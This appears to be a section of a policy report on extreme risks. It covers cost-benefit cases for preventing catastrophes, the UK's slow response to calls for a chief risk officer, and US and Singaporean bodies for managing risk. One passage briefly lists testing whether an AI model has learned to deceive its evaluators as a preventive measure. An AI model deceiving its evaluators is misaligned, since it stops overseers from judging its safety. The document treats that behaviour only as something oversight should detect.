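Shulman and Thornley evaluate catastrophe prevention with the kind of calculation that governments already apply to road safety. Unlike many arguments for preventing extinction, their case does not depend on duties to people not yet born. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and consider a ten-year American programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters.

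They first combine Ord's estimates of 10% for AI and 3% for engineered pandemics with his 5% for full-scale nuclear war, which gives a risk of about 17% over a century, or 1.85% over a decade. They then assume that the programme would reduce the ten-year risk by 0.1 percentage points. Since five billion people are at least five-ninths of the world's population, the calculation for the 330 million people in the United States is:

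*0.001 × 5/9 × 330 million ≈ 180,000 American lives saved on average*

At $7 million a life, the bottom of the transport department's range, this is worth about $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley discount that by 7% a year for ten years, the highest rate in the American guidance they use, which leaves $646 billion. The programme would cost less than $400 billion, so it passes a cost-benefit test. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive.

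The paper describes these assumptions as cautious. If the risk falls by 0.5 percentage points, with a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits come to about $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost. But a reduction of 0.5 percentage points in ten years would eliminate over a quarter of the initial risk, which seems optimistic.

About 94% of the programme's itemised spending is for biological threats, including a national network that would search wastewater for new pathogens. AI research and governance would get up to $10 billion, or 3%, although AI accounts for more than half of the risk in the calculation. A programme can pass the test as a whole even if some parts are poor value, so a finance ministry should ask for separate figures for each part.

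### The same calculation for Britain

A British version needs only a few changes. Britain has about 69 million people, so a global catastrophe on this scale would kill about 38 million of them. The table uses a value of £2 million per life and a discount rate of 1.5% a year, on the assumption that the deaths come at the end of the decade. The reduction in risk is the least certain input, so the table shows results for a range of values.

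| Cut in the ten-year chance of a global catastrophe | British lives saved on average | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 (0.5 points) | 192,000 | £330 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 (0.1 points) | 38,000 | £66 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3,800 | £6.6 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | 380 | £660 million |
| 1 in a million | 38 | £66 million |

The second row is equivalent to each person in Britain paying about £960 to reduce their own chance of dying in the next ten years by 1 in 1,800. That is roughly in line with how much people pay to reduce their risk when they buy safer cars.

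Officials can also work backwards from a programme's cost to the reduction in risk that would justify it. Ord's three-lines plan would cost £8.26 million a year, or about £83 million over a decade. It would break even if it cut the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 800,000. Adding the free computing power he wants for AI researchers raises the required cut to about 1 in 150,000. The government has announced £1.83 billion for a network of biosecurity centres and about £1 billion for other protection against pandemics. Together, these would need to cut the chance by about 1 in 23,000 to break even, before counting any benefit from stopping smaller outbreaks.

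The break-even figure is more useful than a forecast of benefits because officials can use it without agreeing on the chance of an engineered pandemic. They only have to agree on whether a programme could plausibly lower that chance by the break-even amount. Ord's plan probably could, though the officer's recommendations would lead to further spending that needs its own justification.

The table undervalues prevention in one respect. Britain has less than 1% of the world's population, so more than 99% of the lives saved by preventing a global catastrophe would be in other countries. Shulman and Thornley point out that a measure too expensive for one country could be worthwhile for several that share the cost.

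### Objections to the arithmetic

Some critics reject the probabilities altogether. The economist John Kay and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, argue in *Radical Uncertainty* (2020) that assigning probabilities to one-off events creates false confidence, and that people should look for plans that would work in many different futures. The tournament gives them some support, since an average deserves little trust when well-informed people's answers differ by a factor of 100, as they did on engineered pandemics.

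A finance ministry that leaves a danger out of its calculations in effect gives it a probability of zero, which is also a guess. The Treasury already guesses at the risk of disaster when it discounts the future costs and benefits of a new road, because its discount rate includes a 1% allowance for such risks. If that were the yearly chance of total ruin, the chance of ruin within a century would be 63%, far higher than Ord's figure. The allowance also covers risks such as new technology making a project obsolete, so the Treasury does not treat it as the chance of ruin. Still, nobody worked it out from a long record of national catastrophes.

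Part of the case does not depend on such guesses. Shulman and Thornley calculate that their pandemic measures would be worthwhile even if they only made pandemics like Covid less likely. Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures would cost. One or two pandemics in a century are thin evidence, but they did happen, and no comparable argument is available for AI.

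It is harder to show that the spending would work. Shulman and Thornley defend their 0.1-point reduction by asking readers to imagine a large number of worlds like ours and accept that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. They call this a low bar, and it may be, but they offer no evidence from any programme that has already cut such a risk. They also concede that specialists disagree about the effects their nuclear weapons proposals would have.

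Better estimates of effectiveness are possible, though they still rest on opinion. In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. The same experts thought that AI able to match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems would raise this to 1.5%, and that safeguards on AI models and on orders for synthetic DNA could bring it down to 0.4%. A government could check parts of that judgement by placing fake orders for dangerous DNA and counting how many the suppliers refuse.

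If a 1 in 800,000 cut in risk is enough to justify a programme, almost anyone with a frightening story can claim to meet the standard, and nobody can prove them wrong. Bailey's *How much should we pay to avoid the tiny risk* describes a dispute between two economists about how far this reasoning goes. Martin Weitzman argued that some outcomes are so disastrous that ordinary cost-benefit analysis should not apply to them, however unlikely they are. William Nordhaus replied that this conclusion depends on assuming that societies would pay unlimited amounts to avoid disaster.

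Counting only people alive today prevents the worst of this. Under the table's assumptions, even certain protection from a global catastrophe would be worth about £66 trillion to Britain, so a one-in-a-billion improvement would justify spending only £66,000. A calculation that included trillions of future people would have no such limit. The Treasury could deal with exaggerated claims by asking each applicant to explain how their measure would work, then testing the steps that officials can observe. Proposals would also compete with one another, so officials should choose a tested safeguard over a vaguely justified measure at the same price.

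Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck argue, in work summarised by the American Economic Association, that governments should consider all potential catastrophes together rather than one at a time, because each one affects how much it is worth paying to avoid the others. A country that had already given up a tenth of its income to prevent one disaster would find it harder to give up another tenth. It might therefore be right to prevent only three of five disasters, even if preventing any one of the five would be worthwhile on its own. This matters for some climate and defence plans, which involve enormous sums, but hardly at all for an £8 million office.

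Cost-benefit arithmetic also does little to show who should pay. In *The Limits of Cost/Benefit Analysis When Disasters Loom*, Rose-Ackerman objects that the method treats all costs and benefits alike, whoever they fall on. She wants governments to consult the public about measures against disasters. A stronger grid might raise poor households' electricity bills by more than they could easily afford, even if the country as a whole gained.

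### Preparing without a forecast

The government could avoid many of these arguments by preparing for the consequences that different disasters share. A long power cut does much the same damage whether a storm, a software fault or a hostile state causes it. In each case, hospitals need generators, shops need a way to take payments and emergency services need radios that still work. The UK government already does this in part, and keeps national stockpiles and response teams for any emergency.

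General resilience has a good chance of helping with dangers that nobody has listed, and some of it is useful in ordinary years too. A hospital with spare beds copes better with both a bad winter and a pandemic. Officials can also test resilience in exercises. The largest home defence exercise in decades, planned for 2027, will simulate a hostile state's attempts to disrupt the country short of open war, but ministers who take part should learn things that would also help in a solar storm.

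Preparing for such a risk still involves some forecasting. Whether hospitals should store fuel for three days or three weeks depends on how long a power cut might last. The academy found that the 2019 assessment assumed, without clearly stating it, that preparing for the reasonable worst case would also help with milder versions of the same emergency. Britain had planned for influenza, and Covid showed that this kind of reasoning can fail even between similar dangers.

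General resilience is also weakest against the largest risks. It helps survivors recover, so it is of little use when a catastrophe leaves few of them, and the only good defence may be prevention. Prevention usually requires measures specific to the risk, such as checking who is ordering smallpox DNA or testing whether an AI model has learned to deceive its evaluators. Backup generators and mask stockpiles can't replace these measures.

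## What happened when the UK was asked to create these bodies?

In December 2021 a House of Lords committee asked the government to create an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, led by a government chief risk officer. The government praised the report and put off the decision. A think tank, a joint committee of MPs and peers, and a public inquiry then asked for related changes, and in November 2026 a second Lords committee was still asking for somebody senior to take charge. Ministers improved the system in those five years, but they left most of the responsibility with departments and did not create an independent body to check how well departments prepared.

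### The office the Lords proposed

*Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), by the House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee, followed seven months of hearings with 85 witnesses. The committee's members included Lord Rees, a co-founder of CSER and then the Astronomer Royal, and Lord Browne, a former defence secretary. They got permission to read the less secret of the two versions of the National Security Risk Assessment. They concluded that it was "not rigorous enough to justify the confidence placed in it", and thought much of it did not need to be secret.

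The secrecy kept out people who could have found mistakes. Ian Lisk, who chaired a partnership of public bodies that scrutinised parts of the assessment, told the committee that some of those bodies lacked the clearance to review all of it. Leigh Pomlett, who spoke for the supply-chain industry, said he had not known the government had a risk register. Roger Hargreaves, the official in charge of emergency planning, accepted the criticism and said finding independent challenge was "probably our highest priority for the next round".

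The committee proposed a public body outside government departments. It would set standards, audit the country's preparedness and publish its own analysis, with guidance from a permanent council of experts. Its staff would keep a digital library of lessons from past emergencies and exercises, because officials who move jobs every couple of years tend to forget them. They would also list what the country needed to cope with a disaster, and the government would base a spending target on that list.

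Ord wanted the government chief risk officer and the independent experts in separate organisations. The Lords proposed combining them in one office, headed by the officer. This would be simpler and cheaper, and would make the officer more independent of ministers than in Ord's version. But the office would recommend what the government should buy and then audit the results, so it would sometimes be judging its own advice.

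### The government's answer

The Cabinet Office published its *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* in March 2022. Ministers said they agreed with the report's "spirit", accepted many of its recommendations and rejected only two. The table lists the main requests about governance and money, with the government's replies.

| Request, December 2021 | Reply, March 2022 |
|---|---|
| An independent office to audit preparedness | More thought after two other reviews, and a trial of common standards in the meantime |
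| A government chief risk officer | More thought after the same reviews, and a head of the risk management profession |
| A permanent council of expert advisers | The government already took expert advice "where appropriate" and had set up a UK Resilience Forum |
| A digital library of past lessons | Agreed, using existing websites |
| A target for spending on resilience | Agreed with the principle of investing, and promised to explore it |
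| A ministerial committee on threats and hazards | Accepted and already set up |

Lord Browne later told the Lords that the government had "acquiesced in all but two" of the recommendations, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023). That count is formally correct, but it treats the office and the officer as accepted because the government agreed with the principle of better accountability, even though it made no decision about either.

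Ministers said they were waiting partly because of the Covid-19 Inquiry, which had not formally started and would not publish its first report for more than two years. They also worried that a new body might reduce "the accountability of those most responsible for managing risk", meaning departments. This was a serious objection, and ministers and officials raised it repeatedly.

The Lords had appointed the committee for a single inquiry, so it no longer existed when the reply arrived and could not call ministers back for questioning. Peers did not debate the report until January 2023, 13 months after publication. A permanent committee would probably have pressed harder for a decision.

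### A new directorate and a new framework

The Institute for Government's *Managing extreme risks* (2022) came closer to what ministers wanted, proposing that permanent secretaries be made responsible for planning. The government has probably come nearest to adopting that proposal with a set of standards from July 2026. Under these standards, described in Civil Service World's *Senior officials asked to upskill on resilience competencies* (2026), senior officials are expected to show that they can anticipate, prepare for and recover from crises. Better training should improve plans, but it does not settle who is accountable to Parliament when a plan is bad.

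Before publishing its Resilience Framework in December 2022, the government split the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office's emergency-planning team, in two. A resilience directorate took on long-term preparation, and a separate unit ran crisis responses through COBRA, the government's emergency committee. Baroness Neville-Rolfe, a Cabinet Office minister, told peers in the debate published on Parallel Parliament that the split would help the government respond to emergencies.

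The Lords had found that emergencies took up much of the government's time, and the division addressed this problem. Some officials could now work on the effects of a solar storm while their colleagues dealt with a fuel shortage. This may have been the most useful structural change of the period, and it needed no legislation. But it did not provide independent scrutiny, because the directorate belonged to the same department as the people who would run the response.

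The framework also promised a head of resilience to oversee departments' emergency planning, the closest thing to a government chief risk officer that ministers offered. Within weeks, the opposition asked in the same debate what progress ministers had made, according to Parallel Parliament. The post was inside government, and its holder was much less senior than the permanent secretaries whose departments wrote the plans.

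Ministers did more to inform Parliament. According to Resilience First, the Lords had asked for a yearly debate. The framework committed the government to an annual statement on risk and resilience, and Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, gave the first in December 2023. MPs could question him about it, but ministers chose what it covered and no outsider had checked it.

### The committee that kept disappearing

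The request for a ministerial committee should have been the easiest to meet, because a prime minister can create one in a day. The 2021 report traced the problem to July 2019, when the government suspended the committee that had approved that year's National Security Risk Assessment. The Lords wanted the committee restored before the next assessment. In March 2022 the Cabinet Office said it had set up a replacement, a sub-committee of the National Security Council called National Security Ministers.

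By that October the replacement had gone too, because Liz Truss had abolished the National Security Council and its sub-committees after becoming prime minister in September. The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, made up of MPs and peers, asked the government to re-establish a ministerial committee on resilience, according to The Construction Index's *Our fragile infrastructure jeopardises national security, warns report*. Rishi Sunak brought back the National Security Council when he replaced Truss, but in November 2026 the second Lords committee was again recommending a sub-committee on resilience.

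Nobody involved seems to have opposed the idea of such a committee. New prime ministers like to reorganise the cabinet's committees, and few people defend one on resilience when there is no crisis. Any post or body that depends only on a prime minister's decision could disappear in the same way, including the Cabinet minister for resilience that peers now want.

The joint committee also asked for a minister responsible for the resilience of infrastructure, with a supporting team in the Cabinet Office. Michael Ellis, a Cabinet Office minister under Boris Johnson, had said this was already his responsibility, but he refused to give evidence to the committee. Its members called his refusal a severe dereliction of duty, according to City AM's *Government must get a grip on risks to key infrastructure*. A minister with several jobs can claim responsibility for resilience without giving it much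 time, and Parliament has little power to make them do more.

### The Covid-19 Inquiry

The Covid-19 Inquiry published its first report in July 2024. Its chair, the retired judge Baroness Hallett, wanted the government to stop using lead departments for what she called whole-system civil emergencies, which are too wide-ranging for any one department to handle. The Cabinet Office would instead lead preparations for these emergencies, monitor what departments had done, help them fix problems and take unresolved ones to a committee of senior ministers.

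Hallett also recommended an independent statutory body for the whole UK. It would advise the governments in London, Edinburgh, Cardiff and Belfast, assess how well they had prepared and recommend what they would need in a major emergency. She asked for a temporary version within 12 months so that the work would not have to wait for Parliament to pass a law. The body's main functions were close to those of the office the Lords had proposed in 2021, but a statute would have made it harder to abolish.

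The government had said in 2022 that it would consider a new office after hearing from the inquiry. The inquiry then recommended something very similar, so that reason for delay no longer applied. In its January 2025 reply, the government accepted a stronger role for the Cabinet Office in the largest emergencies but did not commit to the new body. Hallett's deadline passed in July 2025. A year later, peers were still asking for an organisation that would report to Parliament every year and would be "marking the Government's homework", as one put it in a debate published by Westminster Brief.

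The Resilience Action Plan, which ministers launched ten days before Hallett's deadline, kept the lead-department model. The Commons statement on the plan, also on Westminster Brief, was mostly about practical help. Ministers promised to keep supporting the local forums where emergency services and councils plan together, and to promote a website that tells households how to prepare. They also mentioned £15 million to fill gaps in protection against biological threats. These measures may well do more good in the next few years than a new institution would, but they do not show whether departments' plans are sound.

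The government has partly met the request for Cabinet Office leadership. According to Parallel Parliament, ministers told Parliament in June 2026 that they had written the Cabinet Office's leading role into the Amber Book, the government's crisis management manual, and had mapped how the effects of a catastrophe might spread. They also promised to publish clearer expectations for lead departments. Hallett had wanted the Cabinet Office to lead the work both before and during an emergency. A crisis manual helps mainly once the crisis has begun, but the mapping and the new expectations should improve preparation too.

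### Why ministers want departments to keep the job

The best defence of lead departments came from Paddy McGuinness, a former deputy national security adviser responsible for resilience. He told the House of Lords National Resilience Committee (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026) that departments have the legal powers and oversee the relevant arm's-length bodies. For example, the energy ministry deals with the network companies and their regulator every week, and a Cabinet Office official who tried to order work on a substation would soon have to ask that ministry for help. Moving responsibility to the centre could therefore leave it with officials who lack the powers and contacts to act on it.

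This is a convincing reason for departments to carry out the work, but not for them to judge the results themselves. An independent auditor could find that hospitals had too little fuel for their generators and leave the health ministry to buy more. The 2021 committee and the inquiry both wanted that kind of scrutiny, so McGuinness's argument does not conflict with theirs on this point.

It conflicts more with Hallett's proposal to abolish the lead-department model for the largest emergencies. Critics of the model say that the most dangerous failures happen between ministries. The 2021 committee thought it encouraged officials to plan for each risk separately, even though one disaster often sets off another. In a small example from the joint committee's findings, reported by City AM, railway drains failed and nearly flooded the National Blood Bank in Bristol. The transport ministry has good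 reason to plan for the effect of failed drains on trains, but much less reason to plan for their effect on blood supplies. Dame Margaret Beckett, who chaired the joint committee, said she had found little evidence that anyone in government was considering how such impacts could combine.

The government now accepts some of this, since it has put the Cabinet Office in charge when a crisis affects the whole system. But it is hard to know in advance which crises will do that. Covid started as a problem for the health ministry, and a cyberattack on one electricity company might stay small or black out the country. If officials wait until an emergency has obviously become too big for one department, the Cabinet Office will take over a plan that somebody else wrote. It would be better to list these risks beforehand and make the Cabinet Office responsible for preparing for each one, with departments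 still doing most of the work.

Ministers also worried that departments would become less vigilant about risks if someone at the centre of government were responsible too. But under the existing arrangements, departments that neglect a risk seldom have to explain themselves until it is too late. A witness at a UK parliamentary hearing complained that the government had never created the chief risk officer a committee had asked for. The witness wanted independent experts who answered to Parliament to scrutinise both the departments and whoever oversaw them, and thought this would make departments more likely to act and find the money. That prediction is untested, because no British body has done this for extreme risks as a whole, but it seems reasonable given that ministers at least reply in detail when the Climate Change Committee criticises them.

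In 2026, the Lords asked Dame Angela Eagle, then the security minister, about a different proposal, for a minister responsible only for resilience. She objected, according to a UK Parliament transcript. She argued that threats were changing and becoming connected, so it made sense for the same minister to cover resilience at the Cabinet Office and both terrorism and the National Crime Agency at the Home Office.

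Her argument works well for sabotage and cyberattacks, but a solar storm has nothing to do with the National Crime Agency. A minister who covers terrorism will also, rightly, drop everything else when there is an attack. Security ministers have also changed often. Dan Jarvis held the post in February 2026, Eagle held it in July, and someone else had it by November. A minister solely for resilience might not last any longer, which is one reason to want a senior official as well.

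The peers who criticised the government found dozens of committees, strategies and action plans with "resilience" in their titles, many of which overlapped. This also supports the government's position, because adding another body could make things worse. A new auditor would be easier to justify if the government closed some of these groups at the same time and the auditor had no plans of its own to promote.

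### What the Lords asked for in November 2026

The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026), published on 16 November, described the government as apparently "complacent" and said that existing plans dealt with a power cut or a cyberattack but not with several emergencies at once. Baroness Coussins, the committee's chair, gave the example of a cyberattack that causes a power cut, then stops transport and empties the shops. Nine retailers account for about 94.5% of the food that British supermarkets sell, so an attack on a few companies' systems could affect most of the country.

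The committee wants a Cabinet minister responsible only for resilience, supported by a chief resilience officer at permanent secretary level. In *Are we ready?*, a commentary for the consultancy SAMI, Williams (2026) adds that each department would have a head of preparedness and that a Cabinet minister would lead the new National Security Council sub-committee. The prime minister would make an annual statement to Parliament. According to The National's *UK national emergency planning 'out of date, underfunded and untested'* (2026), the peers want the minister in place and a single national strategy ready within six months, which would be by mid-May 2027.

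| | Lords committee, 2021 | Lords committee, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Senior official | Government chief risk officer | Chief resilience officer, ranking with permanent secretaries |
| Where the official would work | At the head of a body outside departments | In support of a Cabinet minister |
| Main job | Set standards and audit preparedness | Help the minister lead and coordinate preparation |
| Independent checks | The office's audits and its expert council | None among the committee's key recommendations |

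The official proposed in 2026 would therefore be more powerful inside government but less independent of it. This answers the complaint that risk staff are too junior to influence decisions, since the peers said that existing arrangements lack "seniority", according to LBC's *UK 'seriously underprepared' for emergencies and threats*. A permanent secretary can challenge other permanent secretaries as an equal, and a Cabinet minister could then take an unresolved dispute to the prime minister, which would be much harder for the head of a small outside body.

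The heads of preparedness would resemble the units inside ministries in Ord's three lines, and the chief resilience officer would oversee them. But UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026) lists no equivalent of the extreme-risk institute. If the minister told Parliament that hospitals were ready for a long power cut, MPs would have no specialist body to tell them whether this was true. The minister and the officer would have little incentive to check, because both would look bad if the claim were false.

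To get better information, the House of Lords National Resilience Committee wants the government to publish how well Britain meets NATO's seven standards for civil preparedness, which it signed up to in 2016. The results would be more useful than another general statement because ministers could not choose the standards to suit themselves. The committee also wants a legal duty on companies and public services to run regular stress tests. But the government would still be reporting on its own performance unless somebody outside it checked the figures.

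The two committees' proposals would work better together than alone. A senior officer could get departments to act, and a small independent body could check the departments' work. If ministers will accept only one for now, the officer is probably the better place to start, because the independent body's reports would achieve little if nobody in government had the rank to follow them up. But ministers might then treat the question of scrutiny as settled.

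In a brief first response, a Cabinet Office spokesperson told LBC that the government would "carefully review" the report, and listed its public information campaign, the 2027 home defence exercise and its spending on pandemic security. The statement did not mention the minister or the chief resilience officer. The government normally replies formally to a Lords committee within about two months, so a full answer should come early in 2027.

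### From risk to resilience

The change from "chief risk officer" to "chief resilience officer" between the two Lords reports is less significant than it looks. The officer proposed in 2021 was to lead an office for preparedness and resilience, and the committee had already argued for moving away from forecasting individual risks towards general preparedness. Since then, "risk" has become largely the term of the finance staff who manage departments' internal risks and who set up a centre of expertise in the Treasury, while the Cabinet Office uses "resilience" for its work on matters such as floods and pandemics. "Chief resilience officer" may be what officials would now call the person the Lords wanted in 2021.

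Still, a title affects what people think their job is, and resilience means being able to withstand a shock and recover from it. NATO's seven resilience standards require a country to keep its government running, supply energy, food and water, treat mass casualties, cope with large movements of people and maintain communications and transport. These are sensible tests of whether a country could get through a disaster, but it could pass all seven without having made any disaster less likely.

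The 2026 committee says that prevention is better and cheaper than cure, but much of what it recommends under that heading would stop an emergency from getting worse rather than prevent it. Britain closed its last antibiotics factory in 2025 and imports 80% of the active ingredient for penicillin from China. Larger stocks and a new factory would protect patients if trade stopped, but they would not prevent the war or epidemic that stopped it. Wider cybersecurity regulation is an exception because it could prevent some attacks from succeeding.

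The difference matters more for technology risks. In its summary, the committee cites a warning from the head of MI5 that AI is "supercharging" dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Its key recommendations place emerging technologies under cybersecurity, where it asks for more British expertise. Williams reports that the committee also wants the government to stop treating emerging threats as distant or hypothetical and to include them in its risk assessments, plans and exercises. That would be better than leaving AI among the chronic risks, because departments would have to rehearse for a sudden emergency.

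But rehearsing for an AI disaster is a different job from stopping a company from releasing a dangerous model. The technology ministry would mainly be responsible for decisions about releases, so a chief resilience officer could reasonably consider them outside the role. Ord's officer would have to assign such a risk to a minister and check the plan for it. A chief resilience officer would need the same duty in writing.

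The 2021 committee wanted most planning to focus on the consequences that different emergencies share, but it also wanted a short, separate list of very damaging risks that need their own plans. The government could give the chief resilience officer such a list and require a yearly report on preventing each risk. For an engineered pandemic, the officer would then have to find out how many DNA suppliers check their orders, as well as how many masks the hospitals have.

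## What have other governments built?

The idea of one official for all of a country's risks is older than the Covid-19 pandemic. In *Global Risks 2007*, the World Economic Forum suggested that each government appoint a "country risk officer", similar to the chief risk officers large companies already had, to deal with dangers that cut across ministries. The title did not catch on, and governments that took an interest in extreme risks mostly built other things. The table compares five of these with a proposal from New Zealand.

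| Body | Legal basis | Place in government | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| US assessment of global catastrophic risk | Act of Congress, 2022 | Homeland security department and FEMA, the federal disaster agency | No office of its own; 19 authors for the 2024 assessment |
| White House pandemic office | Act of Congress, 2022 | Executive Office of the President | 15 to 20 staff at its peak, one official in mid-2026 |
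| Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures | Government decision, 2009 | Prime Minister's Office | A small team |
| New Zealand's proposed commissioner for extreme risks | None yet | Would answer to Parliament | Not settled |
| Finland's Security Committee | Government decree, 2013 | Attached to the defence ministry | About 20 senior members and a small secretariat |
| Finland's National Emergency Supply Agency | Act of 1992 | Under the economy ministry | Several dozen staff when Covid arrived |

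### An American law on catastrophe

Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022 as part of a much larger defence bill. It requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk with officials from across the government, including the Treasury, the defence department and NASA. *Title 6—Domestic Security* of the US Code defines this as the risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". The first report was due within a year, with another due every ten years after that. Each must include expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and damage, and a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall over the next ten years.

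The act also requires the department to add a strategy for catastrophes to federal emergency plans. The strategy must set out how the government would meet people's basic needs, even if much of the country's critical infrastructure were out of action for a long time. FEMA then has to test it in a national exercise. These duties concern understanding and surviving catastrophes. The department may recommend new laws, but the provisions on assessment and planning do not require anyone to reply to the recommendations or to make a catastrophe less likely.

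The original bill introduced in the U.S. Congress would have made a more permanent body responsible for the subject. It required the president to set up a committee of senior officials from across the government within 90 days. According to *Senate Report 117-254*, this committee would also have judged whether plans for keeping the government running were adequate for each risk. The final law gave the work to two officials who already ran large organisations. A committee could not have forced an agency to act either, but its members would have had a reason to keep asking what had happened to the assessment.

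### What RAND found

The department and FEMA commissioned the first assessment from a centre that RAND, an American research organisation, runs for the department. For *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) searched academic databases by keyword and reviewed unclassified research on six dangers. Two people worked on the AI chapter. The assessment came out after its December 2023 deadline, and it does not necessarily represent the department's official view.

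| Danger | Likelihood | Evidence | Risk over the next decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Very little | Appears to be rising, by an unknown amount |
| Asteroids and comets | Global devastation about once in 10 million years | Geological records and observations of space | Steady or falling |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80% | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones | Rising |
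| Severe climate change | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades | Rising |
| Pandemics | No single figure | Strong for natural ones, weak for engineered ones | Rising |
| Supervolcanoes | About once in 15,000 years | Clear that they happen, limited on when and where | Steady or falling |

Willis and colleagues concluded that the risk of a global catastrophe had been rising and would probably keep rising. The law asked for an estimate of the total risk over 30 years, but they chose not to focus on probabilities, and their summary gives no combined figure. That choice is easy to defend. The chance of a supereruption in 30 years is about 0.2%, based on geological evidence that one happens about every 15,000 years. Adding that to an estimate for nuclear war that might be almost zero or might be 80% would produce a total that was nearly all guesswork.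 But if a later report gives a total, Congress will have no earlier one to compare it with.

One advantage of publishing the figures that the assessment does give is that others can challenge them. Ord's 2021 plan for Britain assumed a roughly 5% chance of more than six degrees of warming, whereas Willis and colleagues estimated a less than 1% chance of passing even four degrees. The two estimates may cover different periods, but a climate unit would want to know which to use before asking for money.

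Willis and colleagues recommend writing plans for dangers that researchers understand well enough, and funding research on the others. They also list possible measures for each stage of a disaster. They know of no credible way to prevent a supervolcano from erupting, which leaves warning, evacuation and recovery. For AI, by contrast, their options include building safer systems, pausing development until safety protocols are in place and keeping the ability to withdraw a system that does harm. But they treat response and recovery as "not applicable" to AI, because how a disaster might unfold is so uncertain.

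The law fits AI badly because its firmest duty is to plan relief for civilians after a catastrophe, the stage for which the RAND researchers had no measures to offer. It leaves prevention to whoever already works on it, such as the commerce department's AI testing centre. The timetable is also wrong for AI. Pielke, in *Global Existential Risks*, called the assessment an excellent starting point for a continuing discussion, but the law requires a new report only once a decade. The next is due in December 2033. That is soon enough for volcanoes, but a chapter on AI written in 2024 will be long out of date by then.

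### The White House pandemic office

The PREVENT Pandemics Act, which also became law in December 2022, created the White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy to coordinate the work of federal agencies. *David Relman appointed to serve for the Office of Pandemic Preparedness*, from Stanford's research centre CISAC, describes the law as bipartisan. The office had 15 staff at its peak in 2024, according to NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*. Goodman, reporting for CNN, put the number at about 20. Goodman also reported that the office ran the national response to bird flu, including regular meetings where agencies shared their plans, until Donald Trump returned to power on 20 January 2025.

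All of the office's staff had left by the end of June 2025, Think Global Health reported, although the law required the White House to maintain the office. It stayed empty for about a year, until the administration brought in Sara Brenner, an official on loan from the health department, to lead it in July 2026. KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* lists her as director. She had no staff when NOTUS reported on her appointment, though a second specialist had joined the National Security Council.

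The White House told NOTUS that three of its policy councils now handled pandemic preparedness together. Some merging makes sense. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* points out that a separate office had divided pandemic preparation from other defences against biological threats. But the staff did not move with the work: as many as 30 White House staff had focused on biological security at the end of the Biden administration, and at times since then nobody has worked on it exclusively.

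The lack of staff may have held up one of Trump's own policies. In 2025 he ordered a halt to research that might make pathogens more harmful, and gave officials up to 180 days to release new guidelines for scientists. A year later the guidelines had not been released, and a former official told NOTUS that the people responsible kept changing. Former officials often think well of the offices they used to deal with, which may bias this account, but the guidelines were still late.

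In their book *Warnings* (2017), Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism chief, and R. P. Eddy, who had also worked there, proposed a National Warning Office. Its small staff would look for experts who predicted disasters but were ignored by agencies, and would test whether those experts might be right. This would help with a weakness of both 2022 laws, which start from dangers Congress had already heard of. No president or Congress has created the office, and Congress closed its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. If a president created it, the next one could leave it unstaffed even more easily than the pandemic office.

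### The missing risk register

Trump's main order on preparedness, the White House's *Executive Order 14239* (March 2025), says that preparedness is "most effectively owned and managed at the State, local ...". The order gave officials 90 days to write a National Resilience Strategy and 240 days to produce a National Risk Register, according to BillTrack50's *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness*.

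The strategy came out on 24 June 2026, about a year late. IANS's *Trump unveils strategy to shield US from threats* (2026) reports that it covers national security, the economy, public health and infrastructure. The register was due in mid-November 2025. A year later, the administration does not appear to have published it, and the White House did not mention it when announcing the strategy, though officials may have an unpublished version. In November 2026 the White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026) announced a further effort that includes modernising federal systems.

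Even a finished register might do little for extreme risks. According to the National Association of Counties' *White House signs executive order examining state and local preparedness*, its purpose is to assess and quantify risks to critical infrastructure, so it would cover an engineered pandemic mainly for its effects on ports and power stations. Officials can estimate what a hurricane would do to a port, but Willis and colleagues found little evidence from which to estimate the risk from AI or a deliberately engineered pathogen. A register of quantified risks would therefore probably leave out the dangers that most need research.

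Giving states the lead suits floods and wildfires, which vary from place to place, but no state can deflect an asteroid or negotiate a nuclear weapons treaty. NACo notes that the order does not itself move any duties or costs to states. Still, states can expect less help in a complicated crisis. The federal disaster workforce shrank in 2025 and several of FEMA's advisory bodies disappeared, according to the Atlantic Council's *National preparedness starts at the state level with governors*. FEMA is one of the two organisations Congress relied on to carry out the catastrophe act.

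### Singapore's foresight offices

Singapore places the people who study the distant future close to its leaders. Its defence ministry began writing scenarios of possible futures in the 1980s, and the Prime Minister's Office adopted the method in the 1990s. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, the government started the Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning programme within its national security secretariat. The programme built software to help analysts with horizon scanning, which means searching news, research and other sources for early signs of change. In 2009 the government added the Centre for Strategic Futures, which studies long-term trends and trains officials elsewhere in government to do the same.

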